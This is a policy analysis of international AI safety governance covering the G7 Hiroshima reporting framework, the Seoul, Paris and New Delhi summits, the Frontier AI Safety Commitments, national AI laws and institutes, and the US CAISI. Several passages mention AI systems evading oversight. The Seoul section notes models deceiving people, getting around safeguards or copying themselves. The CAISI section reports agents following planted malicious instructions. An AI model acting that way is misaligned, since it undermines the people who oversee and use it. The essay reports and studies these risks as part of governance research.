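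The guiding principles apply to everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code is for developers and lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks throughout a system's life, reporting publicly on what the system can and cannot do, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), G7 ministers decided under Italy's presidency in March 2024 to monitor use of the code and asked the OECD for help. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out a questionnaire that summer, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, and the OECD opened it to all eligible companies in February 2025.

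Japan also recruited other governments through its Friends Group, founded in May 2024. The group has grown to 57 countries and one region, which is close to Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point for the spread of a norm. But members only have to support the principles, and a country without an AI developer gives up nothing by doing so. The group is therefore better evidence of Japan's diplomatic reach than of a norm becoming established. Stronger evidence of a norm is that Italy, Canada and France each continued the process during their own G7 presidencies.

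### What a company reports

Each participating company answers 39 questions in seven sections, covering topics from how it identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content. The OECD sets no page limit, and first-round responses ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most companies described policies for the whole firm, while some wrote about a particular model.

Two reports published on the same day in April 2025 show how much the answers can vary. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), most answers refer the reader to sections of the company's website. When asked how it tests whether a model is ready to leave development, Anthropic gave only a section name. The company can edit those pages later, so it is hard to establish what it promised when the report was published.

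OpenAI gave detailed answers in its report of the same title (2025). It wrote that it will not release a model with a "High" capability for causing certain harms until it has sufficient safeguards, and that a "Critical" rating requires safeguards before development can continue. It also described testing GPT-4o with more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, and named the British and American institutes among its external testers.

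A reader can learn from a full answer like this whether a company has thresholds for dangerous capabilities, who tests its models and how it handles incidents, which would help a bank choosing between two suppliers. The answer usually doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Bogen and colleagues found that companies described red teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most also didn't distinguish their current practices from those they were planning or trying out.

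OECD staff do not review or verify participants' reports before publishing them, and the badge that participants may display does not certify that they follow the code. A model's system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests and risks, is generally a better source for judging that particular model.

### Who reports

The OECD's public list showed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026 as of 19 November.

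| Country of the organisation | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Other countries | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

The increase came almost entirely from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of a new version of the questionnaire in May. Japanese companies had similarly been the largest group in the first year. Many firms apparently report because their own government is promoting the scheme, so participation could fall when the presidency passes to a country whose government is less interested in it.

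The new version is simpler and separates model developers from companies that only build or use applications. OECD (2026) announced at the launch that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. By 19 November, only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank were among those that did not. They may just be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, but half a year was enough time to complete one.

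The frontier developers on the list matter more than the other participants. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years although no law required them to, which few voluntary schemes from a middle power can match. Meta and xAI did not report in either year. Developers from China, one of the two critical states, are not eligible because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has signed up to the OECD's AI recommendation.

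### Japan's institute and its promotion law

Japan set up a safety institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. A comparison by Japan's Cabinet Office lists 31 staff, some of whom also hold other posts, and ¥380 million from a supplementary budget, or about £1.9 million at the document's exchange rate. It calls these resources overwhelmingly smaller than those of the British and American institutes. The Japanese institute has published guides to evaluation and red teaming and helped lead joint tests with foreign counterparts, but it is too small to examine every important model in depth.

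In December 2025 the Japanese government drafted a plan to double the staff of its AI safety institute, as reported in Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants the institute eventually to have about 200 people, roughly as many as Britain's, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*. The institute advises and evaluates but has no power to approve products or fine companies.

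The AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025, whose full title is about promoting AI research and use, is similarly light. It created a strategy headquarters of ministers under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. Companies must try to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and give advice, but the law contains no fines. It also directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, through which the Hiroshima texts could influence how Japanese companies operate.

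Japan made this choice deliberately. Ministers wanted to encourage companies to use AI because adoption had been slow, and a strict law at home would have looked odd when Japan was asking others to accept a voluntary code. The drawback is that Japan cannot legally make developers follow the code it wrote.

### Whether use changes behaviour

Both governments have persuaded others to use what they made, but they reached different groups. Singapore's texts spread most among neighbouring governments, and its testing tools among companies that deploy AI. Japan reached frontier developers, perhaps because it could work through the G7, where a request has the backing of the American and European governments as well as its own.

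There is little evidence that companies then behaved differently. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that several participants said writing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. That may be valuable for a smaller firm, but it is a more modest change than delaying a release or adding a safeguard. The same companies strongly objected to anyone ranking the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. Their concern is reasonable, but without ranking or verification a company loses little by submitting a vague report.

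*A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that companies emphasised European legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If so, some of the conduct in the Hiroshima reports results from EU law, and Bradford's account explains it better than Japan's diplomacy does.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and estimated that 62 per cent of the top 1,000 acknowledge no AI risks. This casts doubt on the OECD article's conclusion that transparency is becoming "a norm, not an exception". Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. These figures suggest that companies left to choose what they report will write about familiar risks. The sample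 leaves out unlisted developers, so it may understate how much the leading laboratories disclose.

Saeri and colleagues suggest following the example of climate reporting, which also began with inconsistent voluntary statements. After Britain made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors. By this reasoning, the Hiroshima framework could be most useful as a draft for a later law, since governments would already have tested the questions and companies would know how to answer them. The comparison somewhat overstates what AI reporting can do, because emissions are measured as a number that investors can compare from year to year, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is.

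Japan itself is moving beyond reports. In June 2026 its government proposed revising the national AI plan after only six months, with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. On 10 July, Takaichi announced a review of the AI law and related rules so that the government could evaluate advanced models itself (Japan's Prime Minister's Office, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Headquarters* (2026)). The G7 is also looking for stronger measures. After its digital ministers met on 20 October, the chair's statement listed a high-level expert group on frontier AI as one option (Akinai, *G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* (2026)).

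Takaichi has been more cautious about new international commitments. In September she promoted the Hiroshima Process at the United Nations and offered to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). In November she called for closer cooperation on AI safety at a meeting in France but did not sign the meeting's closing document (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*).

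That month the government was also preparing to declare that Japan should become the leading AI nation after the United States and China. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026), a Jiji Press report, describes plans to reduce dependence on foreign AI and gain a technological advantage that would make Japan indispensable to other countries. Britain's technology secretary described her country's aim in similar terms in April, but she was relying largely on AISI, while Japan is relying more on robots and self-driving vehicles.

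The July announcement left open whether developers would have to give Japan's testers their models. If they do not have to, a larger Japanese institute would depend on developers' goodwill, which AISI briefly lost in September, and it would have less experience than AISI to offer in return.

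## South Korea, France and India: hosting the AI summits

After Bletchley, South Korea hosted the second summit jointly with Britain in May 2024, France hosted the third in February 2025 and India hosted the fourth in February 2026. A host picks the subject, draws up the guest list and drafts the declaration, and it doesn't need a large market or a frontier developer to do so. None of the three countries had a well-funded safety institute when its summit opened, so these cases help separate the effect of hosting from that of expertise.

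### South Korea's programme at home

South Korea's government treated safety as part of a plan to become a top-three AI power. In April 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol presented an initiative on AI and chips with nine technological tasks. A presidential official told Asia Economy that AI safety was one of the initiative's key focuses and that the government hoped to open a safety institute within the year.

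Officials prepared by visiting Britain, the United States and Japan to study the institutes there, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. These visits are better evidence of foreign influence than a matching name, although they suggest influence from the United States and Japan as well as Britain. The institute opened in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. The plan was to start with ten ETRI staff and some people on loan, then hire about 20 more from 2025. That would make it roughly as large as Japan's institute was before its expansion.

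The Korea Times (2024) reported at the launch that the institute's role was to support Korean companies rather than regulate them. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed around it the same day. In Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*, the institute's first head said its members would share solutions so that safety rules did not become obstacles. The newspaper also reported that the institute had too few people for international work. Korean firms that want to sell AI in Europe or America have to satisfy customers and regulators there, so a public body that understands their tests has commercial value.

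Yoon lost office after trying to impose martial law, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party became president in June 2025. The institute survived the change, but safety became less visible in national plans. Lee's government has 123 policy tasks, five of them on AI. A task on public safety and quality of life covers AI safety along with ethics and trust, according to an overview of state support for AI by Kim Don-jeong (2026) of Korea University. The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 has 12 fields, including one for culture and one for defence but none for AI safety.

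Most of the new money is for building models. In October 2026 the South Korean government announced a frontier model project meant to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. It will invest 4.7 trillion won (about US$3.5 billion), according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 Nvidia chips. Participating companies must match the state's investment.

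South Korea has also worked through standards bodies. ETRI researchers spent more than five years leading work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international technical specification on testing AI systems. It gives an overview of testing in general, so it probably won't settle what counts as a dangerous capability. But contracts and laws can refer to it, so it may stay in use longer than a summit declaration.

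### The Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain chaired the AI Seoul Summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement. Both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

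The ministers' statement is the most specific text on severe risk from any of the four summits. The ministers recognised that a frontier model could give meaningful help to people outside government who want chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

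China took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but did not sign, so the strongest wording lacked the signature of one of the two critical states. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy, records that China had signed at Bletchley and would sign again in Paris.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

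The summit's separate agreement with companies, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, had more effect. Sixteen companies accepted it on the first day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later.

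The full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. The main ones work as follows:

- A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and explains how it chose them.
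- It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
- It publishes all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit, and tells the public how it is carrying it out.

For example, a company might decide not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a nerve agent until its safeguards reliably block that help. The company itself sets the threshold, judges whether the model has reached it and decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

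The commitments give governments a role, but mainly a company's "home government", that of the country where it is headquartered. Companies should take its advice on thresholds where appropriate, and can share details with it that they keep from the public. South Korea was the home government of Naver and Samsung, while most of the leading developers were headquartered in the United States. Britain co-sponsored the commitments, including the priority they gave to home governments, more than two years before the White House held back models from British testers.

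By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from an American organisation that evaluates AI models. They included all the leading American developers. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

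This is a fairly good result for a commitment with no penalty for breaking it, but the hosts deserve only part of the credit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks before the summit, and the commitments drew on them. The other nine companies followed. More than half of the 12 announced their frameworks in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on safeguards and risk management. The deadline was that February, so the summit probably helped spread a practice that three companies had begun. The summit is one of the clearest cases of middle powers changing what frontier developers do.

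The frameworks are weaker than the commitments suggest. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks, and the scores were low. Much of the wording was too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since they compared AI with industries that have managed risk for decades.

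They also note that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish one. Legislatures can more easily require a practice that most of the affected companies already follow, so the Seoul commitments may last longer as legal requirements than as promises.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law's transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields, and safety requirements for frontier models.

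The last set of duties applies to "high-performance" AI systems, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold California uses. Operators of these systems may have to plan for risks and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the science ministry, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). If a system is both high-performance and high-impact, both sets of duties apply, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

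South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI were the first in the world only if one leaves out the European Union, whose duties for the largest general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials called the Korean duties a world first. The IAPP article says the Korean law follows the EU's AI Act and a similar law in Colorado. The law therefore seems to show European influence more than South Korea's own.

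The penalties are negligible for a frontier developer. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$22,000) per violation, and the government will not impose any fines before 22 January 2027, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. Even so, the US International Trade Administration, in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, tells American companies to check their compliance before launching a product in South Korea. A company that wants Korean customers also has reasons other than fines to stay on good terms with the ministry.

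The science ministry will be in an awkward position if the state-backed frontier project succeeds. With 10,000 advanced chips, the project could well produce a model above the threshold, and the ministry would then be supervising the safety of a model the state had invested billions of dollars in.

### France's programme at home

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018. The first phase focused on research and the second on getting businesses to use AI. The state invested €1.1 billion in the second phase, from 2023 to 2025, according to an audit on Vie publique, a French government information site. The auditors found that the government had launched this phase without a prior evaluation. They also judged that progress had been less clear in defence and security, which were among the first phase's priorities.

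France set up the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. It brings together four existing organisations: the cyber security agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a group of state data specialists. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer it jointly.

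INESIA is not a separate legal entity, which helped the government set it up quickly and means its staff stay with their own organisations. This arrangement also makes French spending on AI evaluation hard to isolate. The Sénat puts the secretariat's 2026 budget at €318 million, up €23 million, but that money pays for much else, including ANSSI's general cyber security work. Readers can't tell from INESIA's name whether it prioritises safety or security, because the French word *sécurité* can mean both.

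France's practical contribution to safety at the summit was mostly in cyber security. ANSSI organised a crisis exercise on the cyber risks of AI systems, with participants from public bodies and companies (ANSSI, 2025).

### The Paris summit

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's purpose shifted towards investment along with the change of name. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, about a hundred times what the state had spent on the second phase of its AI strategy. The European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. A new foundation for public-interest AI, Current AI, started with US$400 million.

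These sums are not directly comparable, because much of the French total was for data centres that investors would build over several years, and the European figure was a target that included private money. Still, investment dominated the news from the meeting, which was part of a series that had begun with a focus on catastrophic risk.

The summit's closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, has six priorities, including access for poorer countries, good jobs and sustainability. France also worked with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union to launch a coalition on AI's environmental effects. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had spent seven months preparing, according to its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial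 Intelligence Governance*.

Safety takes up one short paragraph. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they named was to "information integrity", meaning the risk of false or misleading content. They did not include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

The first list of signatories included 58 countries, among them China, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later reported 61 countries. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain wanted more on national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening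 rules for American companies.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity to address the speed of AI progress and its security risks. France could reply that earlier meetings had already covered these issues, and that most countries cared more about getting access to AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar case in a speech, warning against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

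French priorities have changed again since then. In September 2026 France convened a UN Security Council session on AI, and two months later it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Canada also joined.

### India's programme at home

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* gives its budget as ₹10,371.92 crore, or roughly US$1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). The money is for five years and seven pillars, one of which is "Safe and Trusted AI". In a written answer in December 2024, the government gave the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, this breakdown:

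| Component | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Safety is formally equal to the other pillars of India's AI package but receives about 0.2% of the budget, a fifth of what the government set aside for overheads. That is about $2.4 million over five years. Canada's safety institute received about ten times as large a share of Canada's AI package.

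The mission as a whole has also spent less than planned. Takshashila's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that it spent only ₹19 crore in 2024–25. The government cut the next year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the mission spends both amounts in full, it will have used less than a fifth of its total budget after three years. Despite the slow spending, the computing programme had reached 38,000 chips, against an initial target of 10,000, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. Most of the computing subsidy has gone to developers of Indian generative models.

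India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. In its hub-and-spoke design, a small hub within the IndiaAI Mission coordinates the work, and universities, research institutes and companies take on individual projects. The design suits a large country with many languages, because a university can build tests for the people around it. Like Canada's arrangement, it is poorly suited to testing a new model just before release, and the hub has too little money to build a permanent team for that work.

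### The New Delhi summit

India's summit, in the third week of February 2026, was the first in the Global South. It focused mainly on spreading AI's benefits. India organised it around seven themes, or *chakras*, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing. Safety became part of the theme of trust.

The declaration attracted more support than any of its predecessors. It had 88 endorsers on 21 February, and three more countries soon joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The final 91 are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China endorsed it, as did the United States and Britain, which had both refused to endorse the Paris declaration.

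The text they endorsed is very mild. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", while "voluntary" occurs ten times (Indian embassy in Belgrade, 2026). The signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They also welcomed the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practice.

As in Seoul, companies made separate promises. Under the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they will help produce evidence about how people use AI, so that governments can judge its effects on jobs and productivity, and work on tests in languages and cultures that existing evaluations neglect (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). The participants include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, along with Indian developers such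 as Sarvam AI and BharatGen, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*.

The second promise is somewhat relevant to safety, because better tests could reveal gaps in protection like those found in Singapore's red-teaming exercise. But the Indian text is about making companies' systems work better for more people, and it includes no threshold at which companies would hold back a model.

India also benefited commercially from the summit. Its electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected more than US$200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains. The American delegation used the summit to reject centralised oversight of AI and to offer other countries American technology to build their own systems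 on.

### How the wording on severe risk changed

The four main texts differ sharply in how they deal with the worst outcomes. For Seoul, the table uses the ministers' statement because the leaders' declaration contains less on the subject.

| Text | Who agreed | Severe risks | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", with special concern about cyber security and biotechnology | Build a shared scientific understanding and meet again |
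| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Help with chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight | Work on thresholds and aim for proposals before Paris |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries at first, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and Britain | None, only risks to "information integrity" | Keep addressing those risks |
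| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, China and Britain | None | Recognise the importance of security |

The wording became more precise between Bletchley and Seoul, then almost disappeared. The scientific evidence did not become more reassuring over the same period, so the explanation is probably political.

All three hosts steered the agenda towards their own interests to some extent. South Korea placed innovation beside safety in the leaders' declaration and had two of its own companies among the first signatories. France, home to Mistral AI and eager for data centres, promoted open models and investment. India wanted affordable computing and models that work in Indian languages. Each host emphasised goals it was already funding at home. Britain had done the same at Bletchley by choosing a subject that suited its new testing taskforce.

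Host interests are only part of the explanation, though. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, which may explain why the text there stayed close to the Bletchley agenda. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 probably mattered at least as much. The Biden administration had signed the Seoul texts, while the Trump administration rejected the Paris statement and was hostile to global governance at the New Delhi summit. After that change, any host that wanted an American signature had good reason to avoid the subject.

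The drafting of the New Delhi text fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A version dated 10 February in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) has the same security paragraph as the final text. India had therefore settled on the mild wording before the delegates arrived, perhaps because it expected American objections or had never wanted anything stronger.

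### Whether wider membership was worth the weaker text

The case for including many countries is that AI affects hospitals, workers and voters in all of them, though only a few build frontier models. Governments left out of the discussion have little reason to respect its results. A large group can also strengthen its terms later, as members get used to working together. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, saw the New Delhi commitments this way. He told Nolan that having any at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

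Critics answer that the summits gave up the subject that had made them distinctive, loss of control over AI. Hardly any other international forums covered it, while development, jobs and energy already had their own. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that people in New Delhi discussed dangers from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but none of this appeared in the official outcome. Some policymakers thought the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

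The New Delhi summit's 89 countries are well over the roughly 64 whose support Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to need before it spreads rapidly. But the countries did not agree on a standard for how developers should handle severe risks, so there was no such norm to spread.

The size of the group also does not fully explain the weak text. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had recognised severe risks in Seoul, all except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Newcomers did not outvote them, because these declarations depend on consent. Less than two years after Seoul, those 25 governments accepted a text that did not mention the risks, and nothing prevented them from issuing a stronger statement of their own alongside it.

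Seoul had shown how to do that, with a general declaration for leaders, a more demanding text for ministers and a separate agreement for companies. India also had a separate agreement for companies, but it covered other subjects. India could have asked the eight signatories without a full framework to publish one, and the other 12 to report whether they had followed theirs. Most of the large American developers were already in New Delhi, and no country would have refused to sign the declaration because of such a request.

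The Paris Call of November 2026 is much more demanding of companies than the Paris statement of 2025 was, but only six governments signed it, and neither critical state was among them.

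## The United States: a small institute, a network of institutes and control over the models

Most leading AI companies are American, so Washington can affect who uses frontier models without persuading any foreign government. It has also spent very little on its safety institute. The United States is therefore a difficult case for the argument that expertise brings influence. If a country can achieve its aims with a tiny testing budget, the location of the companies may matter more than early investment in safety.

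### The institute at NIST

The United States began working on common methods before governments worried about frontier models. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, according to a background paper from the House Science Committee (2026). The act led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which Singapore later matched to its own testing toolkit. NIST, a Commerce Department agency, develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate AI companies.

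In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. California and South Korea have since used the same threshold in their own rules. They seem more likely to have copied it than to have chosen the same round number independently, because the EU chose a lower one.

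Two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. Congress gave it up to $10 million in March 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and AISI had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

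These agreements were as voluntary as Britain's, and the American institute obtained them with a fraction of AISI's money. It had the advantage of representing the companies' home government, and the Seoul commitments had given home governments priority three months earlier.

### The change of mission in June 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

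The centre kept the old institute's voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gained several new tasks. CAISI was to compare American models with those of foreign rivals and look for hidden weaknesses in the foreign ones. Abroad, it was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help the United States dominate international standards.

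CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published that autumn, shows how these tasks fit together. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. These findings help companies choose a model and also give American suppliers good publicity.

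Britain also renamed its institute that year and removed bias from its remit, but did not ask it to defend British companies against foreign rules. Foreign governments may still trust CAISI's measurements, but they have more reason to check them because the centre's mission includes helping the United States win.

### The third pillar of the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and leadership in international AI diplomacy and security. Safety in the sense used at Bletchley is not a pillar, but parts of it appear under the third.

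Four of the third pillar's seven sections concern who gets American technology. One promotes exports to allies. The other three call for stricter enforcement of controls on advanced chips, new controls on parts of the equipment that makes them, and pressure on allies to adopt matching rules. A fifth aims to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and criticises many of those bodies' efforts as burdensome or vague. The last two cover biosecurity and the evaluation of national security risks in frontier models, where the plan gives CAISI a leading role.

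According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, an executive order issued with the plan set up a programme to export "full-stack" American AI, which includes the chips, the models and the applications that run on them. Such exports could spread American norms in a way that neither Finnemore and Sikkink nor Bradford describes. A ministry that runs its services on an American package also adopts the technical choices built into it, including its safeguards, without signing a declaration.

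The Pax Silica alliance, which India joined at its summit, is part of the same policy. The National (2026) reported in June that Washington was expanding the alliance, whose aims include reliable supply chains and trustworthy systems. Such a policy can work only if foreign customers believe that the supply will continue.

### How the network of institutes began

The United States also started the main forum where the institutes work together. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a non-binding Statement of Intent on AI safety science. They wanted their institutes to share information and make their technical work compatible.

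The United States chaired the institutes' first meeting, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, did not join. Kenya became a member although it had not signed, and China was never a member.

The members agreed to work on research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of countries with less expertise. They also said in a joint statement that risk assessments should be transparent and reproducible, among other things. They ran the same tests in several institutes to find out how hard reproducibility would be.

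| Joint exercise | Leaders | Models | Subject | Lesson for comparing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages | Small differences in how institutes set up a test can change the score |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages | Translations need local knowledge, and people must check automated grading |
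| July 2025 | Singapore on data leaks and fraud, Britain on cyber security | A mix of open and closed models | AI agents | Testers need to agree on an agent's settings and examine how it reached a result |

The second exercise was the most ambitious test across languages. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering five types of harm such as privacy violations and violent crime, into languages that included Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader both varied with the language and the type of harm, so a difference between two languages in the raw scores could come partly from the grader.

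Participants in the third exercise concentrated on problems with the tests, and did not use the results to rank models, because agents are hard to test. An agent takes many steps, so two testers can give it the same task and still differ in the tools they provide or the number of attempts they allow. An agent might also complete a task for the wrong reason, or avoid causing harm only because it wasn't capable enough to cause it.

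The United States chaired the launch and helped lead the first exercise, but after the change of president, Singapore and Britain led most of the technical work. The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises include every member except the United States.

### From safety to measurement

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Removing the word "safety" from the name also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

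The United States remained active. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) said that the consensus reached there reflected many of the centre's projects and that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Britain coordinates the network but does not control what its members agree on.

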